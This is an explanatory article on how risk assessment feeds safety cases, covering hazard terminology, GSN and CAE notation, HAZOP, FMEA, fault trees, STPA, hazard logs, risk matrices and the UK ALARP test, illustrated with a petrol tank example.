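# Risk assessment in safety cases: how identified hazards become argued claims

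## Hazards, risk and safety cases: the basic terms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases, usually for a regulator or customer who decides whether the system may run. Developers of the most capable AI models have recently adopted the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

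The argument draws on a risk assessment, in which engineers work out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and what the system must do to keep the risk within acceptable limits. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should reflect this work at every stage. They warn that otherwise it becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves its writers' existing conclusion without scrutiny.

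### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once measures to reduce it are in place.

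If a pan of hot oil is on the stove in a house with a small child, the oil is the hazard, the pan tipping over is the hazardous event, and the child being burned is the harm. Usually the oil is there and nothing happens. The pan can also tip over without burning the child, if the child is in another room.

According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on how much exposure there is to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm. As an invented example, suppose the child is within reach of the hot pan on 20 evenings a year, the pan tips on one such evening in 1,000, and half of all spills hit the child. The expected number of burns is then 20 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century. A rail around the stove that prevents nine tips in ten reduces this to 0.001 a year. The residual risk combines that lower figure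 with the severity of an oil burn, which the rail does not change.

ISO/IEC put design first, which means removing the hazard, for instance by baking the chips in the oven. Guards and protective devices, such as a rail, come second, and information for the user, such as a warning on the handle, comes last. Design ranks first because a property built into it tends to stay effective, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and users may ignore instructions.

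None of this removes all risk, and the technical meaning of "safe" allows for that. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk is tolerable if society's current values accept it in a given context. ISO/IEC say it is a misunderstanding that "safe" means protected from all hazards. They prefer that people use the word less, and recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". They describe a safe state as one of protection from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. The word "recognized" matters for safety cases because a hazard that nobody has recognized never enters the assessment, however careful the later steps are.

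Not all industries use these definitions. In 2007 the UK Ministry of Defence defined a hazard as a situation or state of a system that may lead to an accident. In the kitchen example, that would be the pan handle jutting out over the edge, not the oil. The Ministry's current definition covers items, events, activities and situations. STPA, a method for finding hazards, defines a hazard more narrowly as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Two engineers using different definitions can therefore count different numbers of hazards in the same machine even when they agree on the physical facts.

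### What a safety case contains

The most quoted definition of a safety case comes from military procurement. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a particular system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry kept this definition in the current issue (2023).

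A safety case covers only the use and surroundings it specifies. A case for a tank that holds diesel at a remote depot does not cover the same tank holding petrol beside a housing estate. The 2007 issue defined "safe" to require that someone has *demonstrated* that the risk is low enough. Under that definition, a system that has had no accidents does not yet count as safe if nobody has argued that its risk is low enough.

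According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry's online guidance for its project teams, a safety case begins at the concept stage, when a project is still setting its requirements, and grows with the design. The safety case report is a separate document that people hand over, summarising the argument and evidence at one moment, for example before user trials.

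A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement to be established, evidence is the data or results that the reasoning relies on, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, a pipeline fills a large tank at a fuel depot with petrol. The petrol is the hazard, and an overflow is the hazardous event because vapour from spilled petrol can ignite. The engineers claim that the tank will not overflow during filling. Their evidence is a set of test records for a switch that detects a high petrol level and closes the inlet valve.

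The argument has to show why those records support that claim. It might include the premises that petrol can enter only through the inlet, that the switch sits low enough for the valve to close in time, and that the tests resembled real filling. Any of these could be false even if the test records are flawless. For the same reason, the Ministry of Defence asked contractors for diverse evidence, so that an error in one item would not invalidate the whole argument, and for more and better evidence where the potential risk was greater.

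### Drawing the argument: GSN and CAE

Long safety arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the thinking behind both to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 account of informal logic, the reasoning people use to justify claims outside formal proof.

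The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) has six core symbols, shown below with entries that might appear in a case for the fuel tank.

| Symbol | Shape | What it holds | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence | "The tank is acceptably safe to fill" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the lower goals add up to the one above | "Argument over each identified hazardous event" |
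| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Test records for the high-level switch" |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Scope, definitions or background documents | "Petrol, arriving by pipeline" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose | "All credible hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a claim or strategy is a reasonable one | "The industry code permits this approach" |

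A line with a solid arrowhead points from a goal to the lower goals or solution that support it. A line with a hollow arrowhead points to context, an assumption or a justification. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks a claim that the writer has not yet developed.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates the notation with an industrial control system. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate, and two branches support it. The main claim in the first branch is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. Under it is a separate claim for each hazard: the first has been eliminated, the second has a probability below one in a million per year, and the third below one in a thousand. The evidence for these claims comes from formal verification (mathematical proof about the software) and a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations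 of failures that lead to a hazard). The main claim in the second branch is that the developers built the software with a rigour that matches the hazards.

In this diagram, the list of hazards and the tolerable frequencies from the risk assessment appear beside the goals as context, and an oval marked A contains the assumption that all hazards have been identified. In GSN, an assumption applies to everything below the point where it is attached, so if the analysts missed a hazard, the system may be dangerous even if every goal in the branch is true.

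CAE has fewer parts than GSN. A claim corresponds to a GSN goal, an argument to a strategy and an item of evidence to a solution. Writers usually put scope and assumptions into the wording of claims and arguments instead of giving each a symbol. Choosing between the two notations is largely a matter of convenience, since neither ensures that an argument is sound. The working group cautions that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts. A diagram does let reviewers point to the specific part of the argument they question. A reviewer of the control system can ask why the main protection system needs the strictest level of rigour when the backup needs only a lower one, and the engineers then have to answer.

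### Where safety cases came from

The practice began in the British nuclear industry. Habli and colleagues place its roots in the 1950s, while Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to 1965. *Regulatory reform*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the Nuclear Installations Act of that year. The dates probably conflict less than they seem to, since engineers can write such justifications before the law requires them. Chemical plants followed after accidents at Flixborough in England in 1974 and Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to European legislation on major accident hazards.

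The Piper Alpha disaster did more than any other accident to spread the idea of safety cases. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first was for regulations to require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992), Barrell, then head of the Offshore Safety Division at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the regulator's work to turn this recommendation into law. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992.

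Under prescriptive rules, a regulator specifies what equipment and procedures an installation must have, and inspectors check that they are there, so an operator can pass every check on a platform whose particular layout makes it dangerous. Under a safety case regime, the operator must set out what could go wrong on this platform and why its precautions are enough, and the regulator examines that reasoning. Paterson, in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, notes that the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 prompted calls for the United States to move from its prescriptive approach towards the British one. UK defence had already made a similar move. According to Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the January 2005 issue of the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 stopped mandating specific processes and asked suppliers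 for explicit arguments instead. Contractors must still show that they comply with every relevant law and standard.

It is hard to establish whether the change has made anything safer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. It consists of interviews, literature reviews and detailed anecdotes, with very little systematic testing. Critics argue that strict standards written for each industry would be a better use of the same effort. Others point to confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find that it is. An official review later found this bias in the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod lost in 2006. Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail, because hardly any safety activity has good evidence of its effect. They think it is more useful to compare safety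 cases with the alternatives.

### From hazard to claim and back

The path from risk assessment to safety case is broadly the same in most industries. Engineers first define the system, including the tank, its valve and switch, the pipeline, the control-room staff, and the boundary beyond which someone else is responsible. They look for hazards and the events that could release them, and enter each in a hazard log, which they maintain for the life of the system. They rank the entries by likelihood and severity. They set targets, which may be a maximum frequency, an integrity level (a graded requirement for reliability and rigour) or the British test that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". They derive safety requirements from these targets. For example, if the target is at most one overflow in 10,000 years and the ordinary controls let the level climb too high once in 100 years, an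 independent shut-off must work at least 99 out of every 100 times it is needed. In the safety case, the engineers claim that the shut-off meets this requirement, show the evidence, and state the residual risk, which an accountable person then accepts or refuses.

The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to keep records that link each safety requirement to its source in both directions. A reviewer can use these records to check that every hazard has led to a requirement, and to find requirements that belong to no hazard. Such a requirement may be superfluous, but it may also mean that the analysis missed a hazard, so the Ministry's notes tell the contractor to consider looking for one. Machine learning makes this tracing harder, because engineers may be unable to identify the part of a trained model that implements a given requirement. In such cases the Ministry asks for alternative arguments,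 so that the hazard log stays valid.

Engineers also have to return to the risk assessment when a claim lacks support. Suppose winter tests show that the high-level switch sticks in the cold. The Ministry calls such a finding counter-evidence and expects contractors to use methods capable of detecting it. The claim of 99 successes in 100 no longer stands, and rewording it will not help. The engineers can replace the switch, add a second one of a different type, forbid filling in freezing weather, or admit a higher residual risk and ask whether anyone will accept it. All of these options require them to revisit the risk assessment, because a second switch can fail in its own ways, a ban on winter filling changes the conditions of use, and the hazard log may not list a frozen switch as a cause of overflow.

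## Finding hazards

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, put the number of techniques for finding hazards in industrial use at more than 100, though analysts regularly apply only a few. Four of the best known produce noticeably different lists of hazards when applied to the same fuel tank.

### The tank

A pump pushes petrol along a pipeline, through an inlet valve and into the tank. A gauge measures the level and sends its reading to a display in the control room, where an operator watches it and stops the pump when the tank is full. The same reading triggers an alarm if the level passes a set height. Near the top of the tank, a separate switch with its own wiring closes the inlet valve if petrol reaches it. This independent high-level shut-off works without the gauge, the display or the operator.

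The operator, the alarm and the shut-off all protect against overflow, but the operator and the alarm both depend on the gauge. If the gauge sticks at a low reading, the display shows room in the tank, the alarm stays silent, and only the shut-off can prevent an overflow. A useful hazard analysis has to identify this shared dependence.

### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a series of meetings in which a team goes through a design section by section and asks how each section could depart from what its designers intended. It began at the British chemical company ICI in 1963, when three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a phenol plant. A modern team has at least five members, including a designer, someone who will operate the plant, a scribe, and a leader from outside the design team.

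The team needs settled drawings and a statement of what each section should do. For the tank and its inlet line, the statement might be "receive petrol from the pipeline up to the set level". The team then combines properties such as flow, level and temperature with a standard list of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, part of, as well as, other than. For each combination that makes sense, the scribe records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action the team wants.

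| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level | Gauge reads low, or operator leaves the pump running | Overflow, vapour, fire | Alarm, shut-off |
| More flow | Pipeline company raises the pumping rate | Operator has less time to react to the alarm | None listed |
| Reverse flow | Pump stops and a non-return valve leaks | Petrol drains back into the pipeline | Non-return valve |
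| Other than petrol | Wrong batch arrives through a shared pipeline | Contaminated stock, different fire risk | Sampling on arrival |

The second row shows the strength of the method. Nothing has broken, but a faster delivery leaves less time between the alarm and the overflow. The first row contains a mistake that a tired team could easily make. It lists the alarm as a safeguard against a gauge that reads low, although the alarm takes its signal from that gauge. The team will notice only if someone asks where the alarm gets its signal. Tiredness is a practical concern because a medium-sized chemical plant with around 1,200 pieces of equipment needs about 40 meetings.

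### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start from a list of parts. They write down the ways each part can fail, then trace each failure's possible causes and its effects on the system.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Sticks at a low reading | Display shows room in the tank and the alarm stays silent |
| Alarm sounder | Makes no sound | None, as long as the operator watches the display |
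| High-level switch | Does not respond to petrol | None, until the level climbs past the alarm |
| Inlet valve | Jams shut | Delivery stops and pressure rises in the pipeline |

The gauge row shows the shared dependence if the analyst follows both signals from the gauge. The next two rows look harmless because the worksheet covers one failure at a time. A dead switch has no effect in normal operation, but the tank overflows if the gauge also sticks, and no row contains that pair of failures. This fits the objective of FMEA, which *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) describes as finding single failures that are hazardous by themselves.

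Analysts usually finish by scoring each failure, often from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. They multiply the scores into a "risk priority number" and deal with the highest numbers first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call the multiplication mathematically flawed, because the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give the same product, 192, as 8, 3 and 8, but raising the severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second. The list of failures can still be useful even if analysts don't trust the ranking.

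### Fault trees

Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. It runs in the opposite direction from FMEA. Analysts choose an event they want to prevent and work down through its causes until they reach events they do not need to break down further. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the event above it, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

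The top event here is "the tank overflows during filling". Suppose, to keep the tree small, that the operator will always stop the pump if either the display or the alarm gives warning, and that the pump always obeys. Under an AND gate, an overflow then needs three things:

- The display gives no warning, because the gauge sticks (G) *or* the operator is not looking (D).
- The alarm gives no warning, because the gauge sticks (G) *or* the sounder is dead (S).
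- The shut-off fails (V).

In Boolean terms, the overflow is (G or D) and (G or S) and V. This simplifies to (G and V) or (D and S and V), since G alone satisfies the first two brackets. Each group is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of basic events that is just enough to produce the top event. Besides the three-event set, there is one with only two events, a stuck gauge and a failed shut-off.

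The result is only as accurate as the fault tree. An analyst who writes "display wrong" and "alarm silent" as two unrelated basic events gets a single cut set with three members, and the tank looks much safer than it is. If every basic event had a 1 in 100 chance, the mistake would make a 1-in-10,000 combination look like a 1-in-1,000,000 combination. Engineers call a shared cause like the gauge a common-cause failure. Gleirscher and Carlan note that specific variants of FMEA and fault tree analysis can cover such failures, so a reviewer should not assume that an ordinary worksheet or tree has done so.

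Analysts also have to identify a fault tree's top event by some other means. This tree omits the wrong batch of fuel because nobody asked about it.

### STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004, on the premise that accidents can happen even when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, the movement set off its touchdown sensors. The software then shut down the engines, as it was designed to do on landing, but the lander was still 40 metres up. Both the sensors and the software had met their specifications. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) divides the method into four steps.

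**Losses and hazards.** Analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. For the tank, these are deaths and injuries, and damage to the depot and its surroundings. Then they name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system. Petrol above the tank's safe level is a hazard because it would spill, and a spark could ignite the spill. Analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint that petrol must not rise above the safe level.

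Next the analysts draw the **control structure**, which shows who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The operator sends start and stop commands to the pump, and the gauge sends the level back. A supervisor above the operator sets the delivery schedule and receives shift reports. Each controller has a *process model*, which is what a person believes about the tank or the values a machine stores. If the analysts have drawn the signals correctly, it is hard to overlook that the display and the alarm both depend on one gauge.

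**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe in four ways.

| Type | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| A needed action does not happen | Operator does not stop the pump when petrol reaches the limit |
| An unsafe action happens | Operator starts the pump when the tank is already full |
| Wrong time or order | Operator stops the pump only after petrol has passed the limit |
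| Wrong duration | Shut-off closes the valve but lets it reopen while the pump is still running |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, they ask why each of these could occur. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) uses four groups of scenario, which fit the first row of the table well. The controller may behave wrongly (the operator is busy with another delivery). It may receive wrong feedback or none (the gauge sticks). Its command may never arrive (a cable is broken), or the equipment may respond wrongly (the pump keeps running).

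Some scenarios involve no fault. Suppose operators find that they can fit in a little more petrol by filling until the alarm sounds. The gauge is accurate, the alarm rings and the operator stops the pump every time. But the alarm has become the usual way to end a delivery, so it no longer serves as a backup. An FMEA would not naturally include this scenario, because no part has failed.

Scenarios are the least structured part of STPA, and newcomers can get stuck on them. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for writing them, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

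A 2021 outage at Google closely resembled a failure caused by a stuck gauge. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a program that reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a smaller quota as designed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody, and the cut caused a significant outage. Engineers had worked hard on how quotas were calculated but understood less well how usage was measured. Falzone and Treynor Sloss find the same imbalance in other systems they analyse.

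### Comparing the four lists

| Method | Starting point | A finding on the tank | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A deviation in one section | A faster delivery, the wrong fuel | A safeguard that shares a sensor with the fault |
| FMEA | A failure of one part | The gauge's effect on display and alarm | Combinations, and danger without failure |
| Fault tree | One chosen event | Stuck gauge plus failed shut-off | Every other event |
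| STPA | A control action | Operators who fill until the alarm sounds | Slow decay, such as corrosion, if nobody draws inspection as a control |

*STAMP Intro* (2019), a set of slides on the theory behind STPA, divides the methods more neatly. It associates FMEA with scenarios that are unreliable but not unsafe, STPA with those that are unsafe but not unreliable, and several methods, including STPA, with those that are both. This division seems too neat for the tank example, where the gauge row of the FMEA is plainly about safety. A careful analyst can find the gauge problem with any of the four methods, but some depend more than others on somebody thinking to ask about it.

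### How much do the lists miss?

Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check an analysis against, so researchers have compared analysis methods with each other or with records of real incidents.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014) reports two workshops that Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One group of five staff spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. A matched group of five spent two hours on SWIFT, a quicker method in which a facilitator asks "what if" at each step of the work. Both groups used the same diagram of the clinic's tasks and had the same experienced facilitators. The FMEA group found 72 risks and the SWIFT group found 61. With partial matches counted as half, each group found about a third of what the other did. The FMEA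 group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and none of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list.

Potts and colleagues then estimated the total number of risks using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. The less two independent searches overlap, the more items are likely to remain unfound. The workshops found 61 and 72 risks, with about 23 in common, so the estimated total is 61 × 72 ÷ 23, or roughly 191. The study's slightly different formula gives 190. Together the workshops found about 110 distinct risks, so on this estimate they missed about 80. The calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to spot. Obvious risks probably appeared on both lists, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate also depends on how finely each group divided its risks.

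Some of the gaps came from the task diagram. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but the diagram covered only the clinic's own work, so the workshops barely discussed that communication. The FMEA group raised whether patients understood their treatment, then set the question aside because it did not fit the format. In the tank example, drawing the boundary at the depot fence would exclude the pipeline company, and so miss the faster delivery that the HAZOP found.

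In 2009, two hospital teams carried out FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl and colleagues checked the teams' lists of failures against incident reports from the same hospitals for the three years up to January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a similar check on lung radiotherapy, where a local FMEA had covered 25 of 38 incidents (66%).

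These studies are small and cover hospital work, which has more parts and is less well documented than a fuel tank. They also provide little evidence about disasters. The antibiotic incidents that matched the teams' lists had caused minor harm or none, whereas most safety cases mainly address rare events that kill people. Still, the studies cast doubt on the claim that one good workshop finds nearly every hazard. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining the results with incident data.

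Supporters of STPA make stronger claims. Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons with traditional methods, STPA found every causal scenario the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Klein (2025), in slides for reliability engineers, describes its output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". But a method that finds more scenarios than others may still miss some, and Leveson and Thomas developed STPA themselves.

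Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more controlled test at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly assigned 21 students to three groups of seven and had them apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements than the other two methods, but it took inexperienced analysts longer, which seems at odds with the claim of lower cost. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by counting the distinct requirements each method produced, so the result does not show what share of the necessary requirements any group found.

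Even a good method may fail in practice. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a multi-year, government-funded STPA project on a high-consequence information system. They scored it on 70 items from SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3. Two did not apply. The standard appeared only in March 2025, which partly excuses the team, but the auditors also found that the team had used STPA's terms without carrying out most of the required activities. The engineers were talented and highly educated, but they had no formal training in STPA, no experienced facilitator and no plan for reviewing the work. A safety case that only cites "an STPA" therefore gives a reviewer very little evidence that the analysis was done properly.

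### Google's pilot

The most quoted evidence that STPA is worth the effort comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) relays the company's 2021 account of a pilot on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding them before the system was built would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents.

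That is a good result for a small effort, if the judgement is right. But the company that ran the pilot made that judgement itself, with hindsight. Mylius does not report a second team using another method on the same system, so we cannot tell from the pilot whether five months of FMEA or HAZOP would have done as well. We also cannot tell from a count of preventable incidents how many hazards the two engineers missed.

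Google has since extended the work. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report hundreds of scenarios from some of its most complex systems, with each analysis taking "engineer-weeks". *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an exercise that took even less work, on a programme that selects training material about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, about 50 person-hours in total. Their slides describe the result as accurate but "not exhaustive", which is more modest than Klein's description.

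### Language models as analysts

All of these methods take many hours of expert time, and language models could do some of the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using them for parts of a modified STPA for products that contain machine learning, while people oversee the critical steps. Developers of such products seldom look for hazards in advance, and the proposal is meant to make this easier. It is a position paper and does not measure what a model would miss or invent.

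Mylius argues that a systematic method suits a language model better than an open-ended request for hazards, because the method splits the work into defined tasks and leaves a record that people can check. That seems plausible for the mechanical parts, such as checking every command for the four types of unsafe action, but it is less clear for the control structure. A model that has only a written description of the depot may have no way to detect that the alarm shares the gauge's signal.

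A useful trial would have to count the hazards a model omits separately from those it invents. If the model lists the failure of a relief valve that the tank does not have, an engineer can check the drawing and delete the entry. When the model omits a hazard, there is no entry to check, and a well-written list of 200 others may discourage people from looking further. Scoring the model against an expert's list would be of limited help, because the two groups at the warfarin clinic each missed much of what the other found.

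### The hazard log

The findings from all these analyses go into the hazard log. Layouts differ between industries, but a typical entry for the tank might look like this, shown vertically to fit the page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | TANK-01 |
| Hazard | Petrol in the tank and arriving by pipeline |
| Hazardous event | Tank overflows during filling |
| Causes | Shut-off fails *and* either (a) the gauge sticks low, which also silences the alarm, or (b) the operator is not watching and the sounder is dead |
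| Contributing conditions | Operators fill until the alarm sounds; pipeline company raises the flow without notice; high-level switch sticks in cold weather |
| Consequences | Vapour ignites and kills people on or near the site; fuel pollutes the ground |
| Existing controls | Operator and alarm (both dependent on the gauge); independent shut-off |
| Ranking | Severity: several deaths. Likelihood: awaiting estimate |
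| Safety requirement | The shut-off must stop the flow before petrol reaches the rim, without using the gauge |
| Evidence | Shut-off test records, including the failed winter tests |
| Source | HAZOP, "more level" and "more flow"; fault tree; STPA, "operator does not stop the pump" |
| Owner | Depot engineering manager |
| Status | Open: replacement switch on order |

The wording of the controls matters because if the log listed "operator, alarm, shut-off", the next reader might count three independent protections. A reviewer can use the source field to find the original analysis and see what the team assumed. The owner and status fields show who has to act, and that the winter test results have reopened the question of whether the shut-off works.

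Potts and colleagues advise teams to record issues outside the agreed scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. At the depot, the pipeline company's pumping rate could easily be such an issue. The depot's engineers cannot control it, but they can record it, ask the company for notice of any change, and check whether the shut-off would still close in time.

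## Ranking hazards and setting safety targets

The likelihood of the tank overflowing is still marked "awaiting estimate" in the hazard log. Without an estimate, the depot's engineers cannot tell whether the overflow should rank above their other hazards, or how reliable the shut-off has to be. Sorting a log of 200 entries requires a quick method, and many organisations use a coloured grid. To set a reliability target for the shut-off, the engineers need a figure for tolerable risk and must calculate backwards from it.

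### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. A team chooses a category on each axis, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. A simple matrix for the depot might look like this.

| Frequency | Injury | One death | Several deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Medium | High | High |
| Once in 10 to 1,000 years | Low | Medium | High |
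| Less than once in 1,000 years | Low | Low | Medium |

If the team thinks an overflow would cause a deadly fire about once a century, the rating is "high". A fire once in 2,000 years and a fire once in 50,000 years both rate "medium", although the first is 25 times as frequent. The engineers can therefore use the grid to see that the tank needs work, but it is a poor guide to when they have done enough.

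Ratings also depend on the rater. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, note that Britain's National Health Service wants a matrix to give consistent results whoever uses it, but that according to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, ratings can vary significantly between raters. A review in the oil-industry magazine JPT also found that most of the papers examined had coloured their matrix cells inconsistently, so that some "red" cells were less risky than some "yellow" ones.

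Careful colouring would fix that last problem, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes one that it cannot fix. Suppose severity and frequency are each scored from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Each scale is split at 0.5, so that two high scores rate "high", two low scores rate "low" and one of each rates "medium". Suppose also that worse accidents are rarer, and that the two scores always add up to 0.75.

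| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |

Hazard B carries four times the risk of hazard A but gets the lower rating. The matrix makes the same mistake with every pair of one "medium" and one "low" hazard. In this example, every hazard's two scores add up to the same total, so the risk, which is their product, is larger when the scores are closer together. The scores of a "medium" hazard are always more than 0.25 apart and those of a "low" hazard never are, so every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. Tossing a coin would rank half of these pairs correctly on average.

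The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that many situations mix frequent minor troubles with rare serious ones, and Vatanpour and colleagues add that risk management itself makes serious events rarer. They tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that donated blood can carry, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The worse infections were indeed rarer (a correlation of −0.81), yet the matrix separated "low" from "medium" correctly, although the "low" category included risks that differed a thousandfold. The matrix reversed the order of some risks only when they added artificial points based on a curve fitted to the real data. Two "medium" points then had risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a virus rated "low" had a risk of 10. The test doesn't establish how common such reversals are elsewhere, because it covered only 12 infections and their severities were assigned by judgement.

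Talbot (2018) defends matrices as an effective way to get timely results from a workshop and to present data, but accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands. Talbot also objects that critics judge a poorly defined matrix without considering the inputs people would really give it. That is a fair point about Cox's example, which nobody would use as it stands. But a team with good enough inputs to spot a reversal could multiply them and skip the matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people tend to favour matrices when they have little or no data. In that case, nobody can check the ranking. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend that matrices inform decisions without driving them. This seems right, because a matrix is adequate for deciding which entries to study first but not for closing an entry.

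### ALARP and tolerable risk

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", rather than to a single acceptable level. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, treats this as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

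This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because a measure can be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. There is no formula for the cases in between, but HSE reports a rule of thumb from its nuclear inspectors. For risks to workers, they start from costs of up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, they use a factor of two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

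Usually nobody does this calculation. Inspectors ask whether the employer follows recognised good practice, and HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason not to follow it. The calculation matters more where good practice is missing or out of date, as it may be for a new technology.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives numerical criteria for the test of whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a middle region where people tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided it is ALARP.

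| Annual risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker's death, above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable |
| Death of a member of the public, above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Anyone's death, below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |
| One accident killing 50 or more, above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

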